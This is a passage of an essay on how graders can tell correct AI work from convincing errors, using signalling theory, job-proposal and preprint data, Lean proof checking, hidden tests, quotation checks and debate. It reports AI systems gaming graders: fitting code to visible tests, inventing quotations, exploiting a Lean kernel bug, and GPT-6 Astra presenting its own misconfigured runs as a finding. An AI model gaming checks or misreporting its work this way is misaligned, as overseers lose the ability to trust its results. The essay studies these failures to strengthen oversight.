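| 12 | 12 | No one | Nothing |
| 2 | 6 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 0 | 15 | Right work only | Which work is right |

In the first case, right work gains 8 by providing the evidence and wrong work would lose 5. If someone finds a way to fake the evidence for 6 instead of 15, wrong work gains 4 and the signal fails, although nothing has changed for right work. Right work then still pays its 2, and the grader learns nothing in return. If instead the honest cost falls from 2 to 0, the signal works as well as before. The evidence separates right from wrong whenever

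cost for right work < value of acceptance < cost for wrong work

The value of acceptance also matters. If it rises from 10 to 20, a fake that takes effort worth 15 becomes worthwhile, so evidence that is good enough for routine work may fail when more is at stake.

Lachmann and colleagues made the same point with a toy model in which signalling up to one's true quality costs nothing and signalling above it is fatal, so all signallers are honest at no cost. Such an abrupt jump is unrealistic, but they proved that smoother cost functions can also keep the cost of honest signals arbitrarily close to zero, provided that the cost rises steeply just above the true quality. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) derives a family of honest equilibria in which the cost to honest signallers can take any value. If the cost is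 negative, they benefit from the signal even if nobody responds to it. A programmer who writes tests to convince a reviewer may be in this position, because the tests also help find bugs.

Penn and Számadó applied this criticism to Grafen's own model. In their view, his equations restrict only the marginal cost, which is the cost of advertising slightly more. The total cost came out positive because he assumed that the worst males lose nothing. In the example above, the middling male stays honest because posing as the best would cut his survival from 8.7% to 0.8%. The survival he has already given up does not deter him from cheating. Penn and Számadó therefore regard the model as support for Zahavi's 1977 idea, not for the claim that waste makes signals honest.

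A signal can distinguish right work from wrong work even when the evidence takes the same effort to produce for both, provided the benefits of acceptance differ. Suppose that effort is equivalent to 5 points, and the producer gains 10 points when right work is accepted but only 4 when wrong work is, perhaps because users soon discover the fault and return it. Producing the evidence then leaves the producer 5 points ahead if the work is right and 1 point behind if it is wrong.

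### How defenders of costly signalling reply

Grafen later helped to extend his model in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018). They accept that honest signallers need not lose much by signalling, and try to explain why some do. In their model, the signal begins as a trait with another use, such as a bird's tail, which helps it fly. The best tail length for flying increases with the bird's quality. Once females judge males by their tails, males benefit from growing them longer than is best for flying.

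How far tails grow beyond the useful length depends on how strongly that length was linked to quality to begin with. If good and poor males need very different tails for flying, a poor male has to grow a tail far from his own best length to pass as a good one, so good males have little need to exaggerate. If the useful lengths are similar, faking does a poor male little harm at first, so good males have to exaggerate a lot to stand out. In the model, halving the strength of the link doubles the limit that the exaggeration approaches. In both cases, signals stay honest because faking high quality would do a poor male more harm than good.

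*Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) defends a broad version of costly signalling theory. Some biologists had not counted a signal as costly if punishment was what kept it honest, partly because honest signals of this kind can have no cost. Fraser replies that this ties the theory too closely to Zahavi's first version, when its central idea is that deception is possible but does not benefit the deceiver, and punishment is one way to ensure that.

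After these replies, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon the handicap principle, and *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) proposes describing signals in terms of trade-offs instead of costs. But both sides agree that cheating must lose the cheater more than it gains. So a check that makes correct work more laborious helps only if it makes faking harder still. Biernaskie and colleagues add a qualification. Where correct and incorrect work naturally look much alike, correct work may need extra effort to stand out.

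### Cues, indices and punished signals

A cue is a trait that conveys information but did not evolve to do so. Biernaskie and colleagues mention a study of barn swallows in which the best tail length for flying would convey almost all of what a female needs to know about a male. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a self-contradictory argument was a cue that the answer was wrong. Training on approval removed the contradictions without making the answers more correct. A cue that graders find useful will probably lose its value if their ratings become the reward.

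An index is a sign physically linked to a quality, so an individual without the quality cannot produce it. The usual examples are the calls of toads and red deer, which are thought to reveal body size because of the animals' anatomy. It can be hard to tell whether an animal is unable to produce a signal or would lose more than it gained by doing so. Some biologists argued that weak stags are physically unable to roar like strong ones, and others that they can but suffer more for it. Penn and Számadó therefore recommend calling a trait a putative index until someone has demonstrated the physical constraint.

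The closest thing to an index in AI work is probably how a program behaves when the grader runs it on an input chosen after the program was written. The "/safedir" program opens a file in "/safedir-private" because of how its code works, and an explanation cannot change that. A log is an index only if the system cannot alter it. The log in Lang and colleagues' installation example did not qualify because the system could suppress error messages. A log kept by separate software that the system cannot access would come closer.

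In the third case, anyone can produce the signal with few resources, but receivers punish those who misuse it. The standard example, which Lachmann and colleagues call somewhat contentious, is the black bib of the male sparrow. A bib takes few resources to grow, yet it indicates fighting ability. Other sparrows can test a doubtful bib by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their ability. A peahen cannot test a peacock this way, because the quality of his genes shows only later, in his offspring. Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals with conflicting interests will use signals that take few resources for things that receivers can verify, and signals that take many for things they cannot.

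A system's statement that it has run the tests is like a sparrow's bib, because it takes one sentence whether it is true or false. Later checks can make such a statement informative. In the earlier example, acceptance earns 10 and faking the evidence for wrong work takes away 6. Suppose the grader later checks a quarter of all accepted items, always recognises a fake, and then withdraws the acceptance. Faking still earns 0.75 × 10 − 6 = 1.5 on average, so it remains worthwhile. A further penalty of more than 6 for each detected fake makes the average gain negative.

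Punishment works only if receivers are willing to spend time and effort checking signals. Receivers who misread honest signals also punish honest signallers, and Lachmann and colleagues expect this to favour signals that are precise and easy to read. Fraser suggests that this kind of enforcement may be mainly human, citing a 2005 review whose authors knew of no documented case in which animals retaliated against individuals they recognised as consistently deceptive.

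Punishment may deter faking for longer than the difficulty of producing a signal does. Lachmann and colleagues point out that when a signal is hard to produce, natural selection favours signallers who find easier ways to produce it, and enough such innovations could make the signal worthless. When receivers punish signallers instead, the signallers cannot reduce the punishment, and receivers have little reason to.

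### What "cost" could mean in AI training

A language model does not grow tired or risk its life, so "cost" needs another meaning here. It could mean how hard it is for training to find each way of earning the reward, though this is an inference, not an established result. By this definition, a signal is reliable if training finds the correct way of producing it more easily than a way of faking it.

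Under the earlier formula for idealised approval training, if a right answer and a wrong one get the same score, training does not change the odds between them. Those odds depend on how often the system produced each answer before training. Suppose that 1,000 attempts before training include 50 right programs that pass a check and 1 wrong program that passes it. If the check decides the score and training makes passing programs common, about 2% of them will be wrong. Suppose the grader instead relies on a confident explanation, and the same 1,000 attempts include 50 right programs and 200 wrong ones with such an explanation. After training on that evidence, 80% of the programs the grader accepts would be wrong.

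These numbers depend on the task as well as the evidence. If a harder task reduces the number of correct programs from 50 to 1, half of the programs that pass the same check would be wrong. This resembles Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that honesty persisted during training when honest attempts succeeded often enough, given the reward.

Real training also differs from the formula in ways that can make fraud easier to learn. If almost convincing evidence earns partial credit, the system can improve a fake step by step. Training also reinforces a trick on every task where it works, while each correct solution may be useful for only one. A habit of inventing quotations, for example, could earn approval on any question whose sources the grader does not look up.

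Before training begins, developers could estimate how hard a signal is to fake. They could give the system work they know to be wrong, instruct it to produce the signal anyway, and count how often it succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. They would then compare this with how often it succeeds for correct work. A low success rate for wrong work would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the system may make far more attempts during training and find a trick that the trial missed.

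### Why length, polish, confidence and computing time fail

A language model generates true and false paragraphs in the same way, so it can write a long answer about as easily when the work is wrong as when it is right. It can also write a polished explanation of a program that does not work. Like the evidence in the table that costs everyone 5, neither length nor polish helps a grader tell correct work from incorrect work. Specific details can still help if the grader checks them, but then the evidence comes from the check rather than the length.

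A confident tone is even easier to fake, since "certainly" takes no more effort to write than "possibly". Stated confidence can become informative in the same way as a sparrow's bib if someone checks it against outcomes and penalizes the system more for a confident error than for a hesitant one.

Computing time costs real money and comes closest to what Zahavi meant by waste, but a system that has found no solution can run for as long as one that has, and may well run longer because it has no solution to stop at. If a grader trusted work more the longer it took, the easiest response would be to take longer on everything. Making computing time more expensive would not help either, because it would move everyone from the row where all submitters provide the evidence to the row where none do.

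### Job applications after ChatGPT

Economists had a theory of such signals before biologists did. In 1973 Michael Spence described how employers could learn about applicants' ability from their education, even if the education taught nothing useful, as long as less able people found it harder to obtain. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened when a signal of this kind took almost no effort to produce.

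Galdin and Silbert used records from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. The sample covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website introduced its own tool for writing proposals. Employers could not tell which proposals were written with it. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18 on nine criteria, giving double weight to the five about how well the proposal fitted the job. They measured effort by the time between an applicant's first click on the job and the application.

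Before ChatGPT, a proposal whose score was one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67. In the last months of the sample, from late March 2024, that figure fell to $14.85. Before ChatGPT, each additional point also went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that a hired freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating, but this difference almost disappeared in the later period. Effort still predicted a five-star rating nearly as well as before. But among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took more time had lower scores, so employers could no longer infer effort from the text.

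Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 points and 155 words, compared with 5.2 points and 89 words for proposals before ChatGPT. Scores across all applications varied more than before, but they no longer indicated who would do the job well. Employers still favoured high scores to some extent. This fits a claim by Számadó and colleagues that a signal can persist without being honest even on average. For graders, it means that continued trust in a signal is poor evidence that the signal is still reliable.

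The older signal had also taken little effort to produce. Applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing a proposal, which supports the view that a signal can be honest without taking much effort. By contrast, general writing quality and a professional tone made no clear difference to employers before ChatGPT once they could see how well the proposal fitted the job. This is probably because an applicant could polish one text and send it to every employer, but had to tailor it again for each job.

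Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal altogether by building a model of the market from the earlier data and removing the proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, which more than made up for the weaker hires and left employers slightly better off overall, by less than 1%. The real market had lost only part of the signal, so these figures don't describe what happened there. The finding about five-star ratings also has a weakness, because only hired workers have ratings, and the later period included just 1,659 such cases.

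### Scientific papers

Fluent prose also lost its value as a signal in research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify papers that language models had helped to write, it looked for typical differences in wording between abstracts from before 2023 and GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from word frequencies that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024.

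Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. As a rough indicator of quality, they recorded whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. The papers written with a language model had more complex writing on average. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2024.

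The study cannot show that language models caused the reversal. Authors with weaker results may rely on the models more, and reviewers may mark papers down when the prose sounds artificial. The detector examined only abstracts and would miss heavily edited text. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, especially since some papers had only a few months to get through review. Even so, the reversal appeared in all three archives studied and with several other measures of style, including promotional language.

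Some researchers may benefit when polished prose no longer indicates good research. After researchers began to use language models, they posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive, and the increase was generally largest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions. Some of them had probably been at a disadvantage because reviewers took awkward English as a sign of weak research. But Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers who can no longer rely on the prose may turn to the authors' reputations and universities. Those are harder to fake, but they are evidence about the authors' past, not the paper. To judge the paper itself, a reviewer has to examine the data, methods and reasoning, which takes longer than judging the prose.

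## Checks a machine can run: proofs, tests and traceable evidence

A computer can help examine data, methods and reasoning by checking a proof step by step, running a program on new inputs, looking up a quotation or repeating a calculation. Fluent writing doesn't change the results, so they should be harder to fake than polish or a confident tone. But each check tests something narrower than what the grader set out to learn, so it can miss errors.

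### How a proof checker works

A formal proof spells out an argument in steps so small that a computer can check each one against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A user gives Lean a statement and a proof, both written in Lean's programming language. The proof can cite results from a shared library called mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Other parts of Lean help people find proofs, but according to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel checks whatever they produce, so bugs in those parts don't let false theorems through.

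Every odd number is one more than an even number, so a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even can write them as 2*k* + 1 and 2*m* + 1. Their sum is 2(*k* + *m* + 1), which is even, and the kernel can confirm each step of this algebra. A proof that the sum is odd would need a whole number *j* for which 2(*k* + *m* + 1) = 2*j* + 1. No such number exists, so the kernel would reject the proof, however persuasive the text around it. Authors can write the placeholder "sorry" where a step is missing, but Lean has a command that lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, including the placeholder.

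A false theorem can therefore pass only through a flaw in the checker or the software around it. This happened in July 2026 with the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, will eventually produce 1. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that contained no placeholder and that Lean accepted, but it relied on a bug in the kernel. The developers fixed the bug an hour after someone reported it, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Using two checkers makes faking a proof harder but does not rule it out. A second, independently written checker did not have this bug but had a different one, and the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that a single proof could exploit both.

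The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises people to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Its strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. The grader writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, because Lean code can run commands on the grader's computer, and then checks that the proof proves exactly the grader's statement.

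Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. Hales puts the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, at about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Written job proposals lost much of their value as a signal when they became this much easier to produce, but formal proofs have kept theirs because false statements did not become easier to prove.

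Checking a proof by machine can still take a lot of computing power. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to check the Fermat proof. The proof was 13 million lines long, and his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

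### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers", which include 0. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove would not be caught this way.

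Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example from the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trick depends on how Lean subtracts natural numbers. They cannot be negative, so when the answer would fall below 0, Lean gives 0 instead. A simple version goes like this:

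1. The intended statement is that for every even number *n* from 6 upwards, there are primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* = *n*.
2. Someone rewrites the equation as (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0, which looks equivalent.
3. For *n* = 20, choose *p* = 3 and *q* = 3. In ordinary arithmetic 6 − 20 is −14, but with natural numbers Lean gives 0, so the pair counts as a solution.
4. The same pair works for every larger even number, so the proof takes a few lines.

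Karazoupis's version passed six kernel checks. In an ordinary calculation over 999,998 even numbers, the pair then gave the right sum for only one, 6. The proof was valid, but it proved something trivial. A grader could have caught this by trying the number 20, without reading the proof.

Karazoupis created the error on purpose, so the example shows that such errors can pass but not how common they are. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* looked for accidental errors in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and a computer could certify 398 of them as real defects. Some were vacuous theorems, whose conditions nothing can satisfy. For example, a theorem about even primes greater than 2 is true whatever it concludes, because there are no such primes. These problems were written to test AI systems, so the error rate in research papers may be different.

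Statements in advanced mathematics are harder to check because they rest on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right, probably because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. A proof would not expose a definition that was too broad.

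People can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, and some of the code proved intermediate results. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from partway through the paper. Three papers released without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error, which a full formal proof would have exposed.

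Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding any formal proof of a theorem from faithfully translating a particular written proof. An AI system rewarded for finding a proof Lean accepts can change the argument. They report that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also proved that resolving every ambiguity in written mathematics is harder than any problem a computer can solve, although this is a worst-case result and many texts are less ambiguous.

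How much such a mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Cole (*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, 2026) that mistakes in stating problems are serious, but he was less worried about inconsistencies in how a proof is argued if the result holds. The formal version is enough for a reader who only needs the theorem, but not for one who wants to reuse the written method in another problem.

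### A proof that nobody had understood

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard methods' answers is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

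Here the work was correct but looked wrong, and a hurried reviewer who judged by clarity would probably have rejected it, like a farmer who pulls up rice because it looks like a weed. The formal proof guarded against that mistake. People still had to confirm that the definitions in the file matched the conjecture, which should be much less work than following the argument, and then find out why the result is true.

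### Answers that are quick to check

Some answers need no long proof. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, nearby points never end up in the same place. The conjecture was that distant points never do either, so one could always reverse the rule.

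In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample with three variables. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, it turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(1 + 3*u*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(1 + 3*u*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the rule meets the condition. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all become (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine which point it came from. For the second point, the last of the three formulas gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and a reader can work out the others the same way.

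*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, describes this verification as extremely quick but a brute-force search as very unlikely to have found the example. The determinant could have contained 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which had to cancel, while a rule of this kind has only about 120 adjustable numbers in each formula. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the counterexample with Isabelle, a different proof checker, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

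A wrong counterexample would fail the same arithmetic check, so a system can pass only by finding a real one. The statement is also short enough for a mathematician to see that it is the right one. Few tasks have answers like this. When one does, a grader should ask for the answer in a form that anyone can check, such as an input on which a program fails, before asking for an explanation.

### Tests the system has seen and tests it has not

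Most programs have no formal proof, so developers run them on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. A pass is weaker evidence if the system could use the tests while it was learning or working, because it can then pass by fitting the program to those inputs. In the extreme case, a program that should square numbers could return 9 for 3 and 16 for 4, but fail on 5. In a milder case, training with Wen and colleagues' two-test reward produced wrong programs that passed their graders' simple tests.

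A hidden test is one that had no influence on the program. Suppose a program gives the wrong result for a fraction *f* of all inputs. If the grader draws *n* hidden inputs at random, the chance that the program passes them all is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing 2 tests | Chance of passing 34 tests | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 3% | Almost 0% |
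| 1% | 98% | 71% | Almost 0% |
| 0.01% | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 90% |

Random hidden tests therefore usually catch frequent faults but often miss rare ones. Few random file paths would expose the fault in the "/safedir" program, but a tester who knows how such programs usually go wrong can find it with one well-chosen path. An intruder would also choose inputs deliberately, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that a program is secure.

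Tests also stop being hidden if someone uses them to choose between programs. A program that fails on 10% of inputs has only a 3% chance of passing 34 random tests. But if a system writes 100 such programs with unrelated faults and submits whichever one passes, there is about a 94% chance that at least one will pass. The grader should keep some tests out of this selection and run them where the system cannot edit or skip them.

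### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. As Epoch AI explains, an AI system gets a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a change. A program then runs tests that should pass once the problem is fixed, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked how many of the changes that pass would satisfy the software's maintainers.

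Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 problems, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The AI systems ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI systems' approval rates by 68%. An AI system with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

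After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the systems scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Test scores also seemed to rise about 10 points a year faster than maintainer scores, but that difference was barely distinguishable from noise when METR counted only the models that were the best available at the time.

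These figures are not a rate of convincing errors, because they include changes that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. Other changes passed the tests but failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the software. The newer study is better evidence than METR's earlier comparison, which covered 18 tasks and one AI system and used METR's own staff as reviewers. But the AI systems in the newer study had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic checks. Newer systems may also do better.

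Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that such tests were often written for one particular repair, so a different repair that also works may fail. This seemed to be rare in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a change for only one of those problems.

### Matching quotations to their sources

A system can support a written answer with exact quotations and cite the source of each one. A program can then fetch each source and check that it contains the quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. The invented quotations that earned approval in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have failed this check, provided that the grader's program, not the system, fetched the source.

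A program that checks quotations against their sources should require an exact match, with every omission marked. If a source reads "The treatment did not reduce deaths among patients over 65" and a quotation drops the word "not", nine of the ten words still match, so a program that accepts a 90% match would pass a quotation with the opposite meaning.

Even exact quotations can mislead if the system selects them because they support its claim. Suppose that 80% of the relevant passages in a large collection support a claim when it is true, and 20% do when it is false. If a grader picks three passages at random, all three are (0.8/0.2)³ = 64 times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. Now suppose the system searches 20 passages and quotes three that support the claim. It will almost certainly find at least three if the claim is true, but it will also find them about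 79% of the time if the claim is false. The three quotations, though genuine, are then only 1.26 times as likely if the claim is true, so they give the grader almost no evidence for it.

Choosing the passages independently of the answer restores much of their value as evidence. A program can show the paragraph around each quotation and list every other passage in the source on the same subject, including those the answer left out. Checking whether a passage supports the claim is harder to automate. Moshkovitz complained that the citations in the Unique Games paper were often irrelevant and confusing, which a program could not have detected by confirming only that the cited works existed.

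### Running an analysis again

If the system provides the code behind a report's numbers, the grader can trace them by downloading the data from the original source, running the code on a clean computer with the same software versions, and comparing the results with the report. A match shows that the code and data produce those numbers. This check catches invented figures, copying mistakes and results that the system has changed by hand.

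A system that controls the code can pass a careless rerun by writing the desired result directly into the code. The grader can detect this by shuffling the data and rerunning the code. If a report finds that a medicine shortens illness, randomly reassigning the recovery times among the patients should make the effect disappear, apart from chance variation, but a result written into the code would stay the same.

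Code that really performs the reported analysis can also reproduce a false finding. Suppose a medicine does nothing, but the system tries 20 unrelated ways of analysing the trial, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. The chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the report contains only that analysis, rerunning the code will give the same result every time. If the grader instead applies the analysis to data the system has never seen, a lucky result has only a 5% chance of appearing again. But if the clinic recorded recovery times wrongly, new data from the same source would contain the same errors, and all of these checks could still succeed.

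### The checks compared

| Evidence | Cost of honest production | Difficulty of faking | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | High in the past, now falling quickly | Very high, since a false statement needs a flaw in the checker | The statement may not mean what people think, and the written argument may differ |
| Answer that is quick to check | Often high, because someone has to find it | Very high if the check is complete | Few tasks have such answers |
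| Tests the system has seen | Low | Low, since the program can fit the tests | Any other input |
| Hidden tests | Low for the system, moderate for whoever writes them | High for frequent faults, low for rare ones | Rare inputs, and qualities that nobody tests |
| Exact quotations | Low | High for invented words, low for selected ones | Context, relevance and the source's own errors |
| Rerun from original data | Low if the system keeps its code | Moderate, and higher if the grader shuffles the data | Faulty data, an unsuitable method or a lucky choice of analysis |

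## Checks that depend on human judgement

People have to judge whether a research plan deserves a year of someone's time, or whether a company has chosen the right strategy, because no program can settle such questions. Experienced people often disagree about the answers, and wrong work may then pass because nobody can say with confidence that it is wrong.

### How hard it is to judge a research proposal

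*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this difficulty for proposals in AI safety. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored one at least two points above the other.

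They then asked AI models to predict which proposal the researcher had preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, while every other model's score was consistent with guessing. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance. Astra scored lower, which means it tends to pick the proposals the experts rejected, unless the result was bad luck.

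The 77% comes from easy cases, because the selection kept only clear preferences. Agreement was much lower across all the scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
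| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Discussion therefore didn't help in general. It may have helped people who were already sure, or taught them when to be sure, but the figures for strong confidence come from only 65 to 76 comparisons each. Baig and colleagues attributed about 37% of the disagreements between partners to misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or not knowing earlier work, which more time and care might fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about experimental results or different views on what makes a proposal valuable. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

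These labels are also opinions rather than gold labels, because nobody had to carry out the proposals to produce them. If each pair has a right answer and researchers err independently, 77% agreement means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. Shared mistakes would also raise agreement, as could happen if the researchers had all learned to admire the same kind of project.

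Even if the labels were always right, a grader who picks the better of two items 77% of the time has a separation of only about 1. In the earlier calculations, such a grader accepted about 95% of errors when errors were rare. A grader who picks the better item 60% of the time has a separation of about 0.4.

The models' mistakes suggest what kind of wrong work they would accept. Some changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A proposal could therefore gain an AI grader's approval by following the question closely.

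In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

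*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a convincing error from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would look like a real result to anyone who didn't check the limit. A score of 65% can also overstate the quality of the work, because a model may satisfy the easier items on the list and fail the ones that matter. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it.

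### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that a second AI system could help the human judge. Two systems defend opposing answers to a question, taking turns to make short arguments and challenge each other's claims. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which training then rewards. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

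Suppose two systems disagree about the sum of 1,024 receipts. One gives the correct total, £50,000, and the other gives £60,000. The judge has no time to add up the receipts, but can require the second system to give a total for each half of the pile. Those two figures must sum to £60,000, so at least one of them is wrong, and the first system only has to point to that half. The second system must then split that half in the same way, which again requires a false figure. After ten splits, the disagreement is about one receipt, which the judge can read.

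Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of problems by debate than by reading a single argument. In terms of the cost test, work has to survive objections from an opponent as capable as its author, and those objections should fail if the work is right.

Early trials of debate with human judges gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave readers one argument for each of two answers to a hard question about a text, and the arguments did not help them choose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters replied to each other over several rounds. Only the debaters had read the story in question, but software marked any quotation that matched the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without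 help. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. More persuasive arguments misled graders in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where a single system argued unopposed. The results may differ because, in a debate, the opponent also becomes more persuasive.

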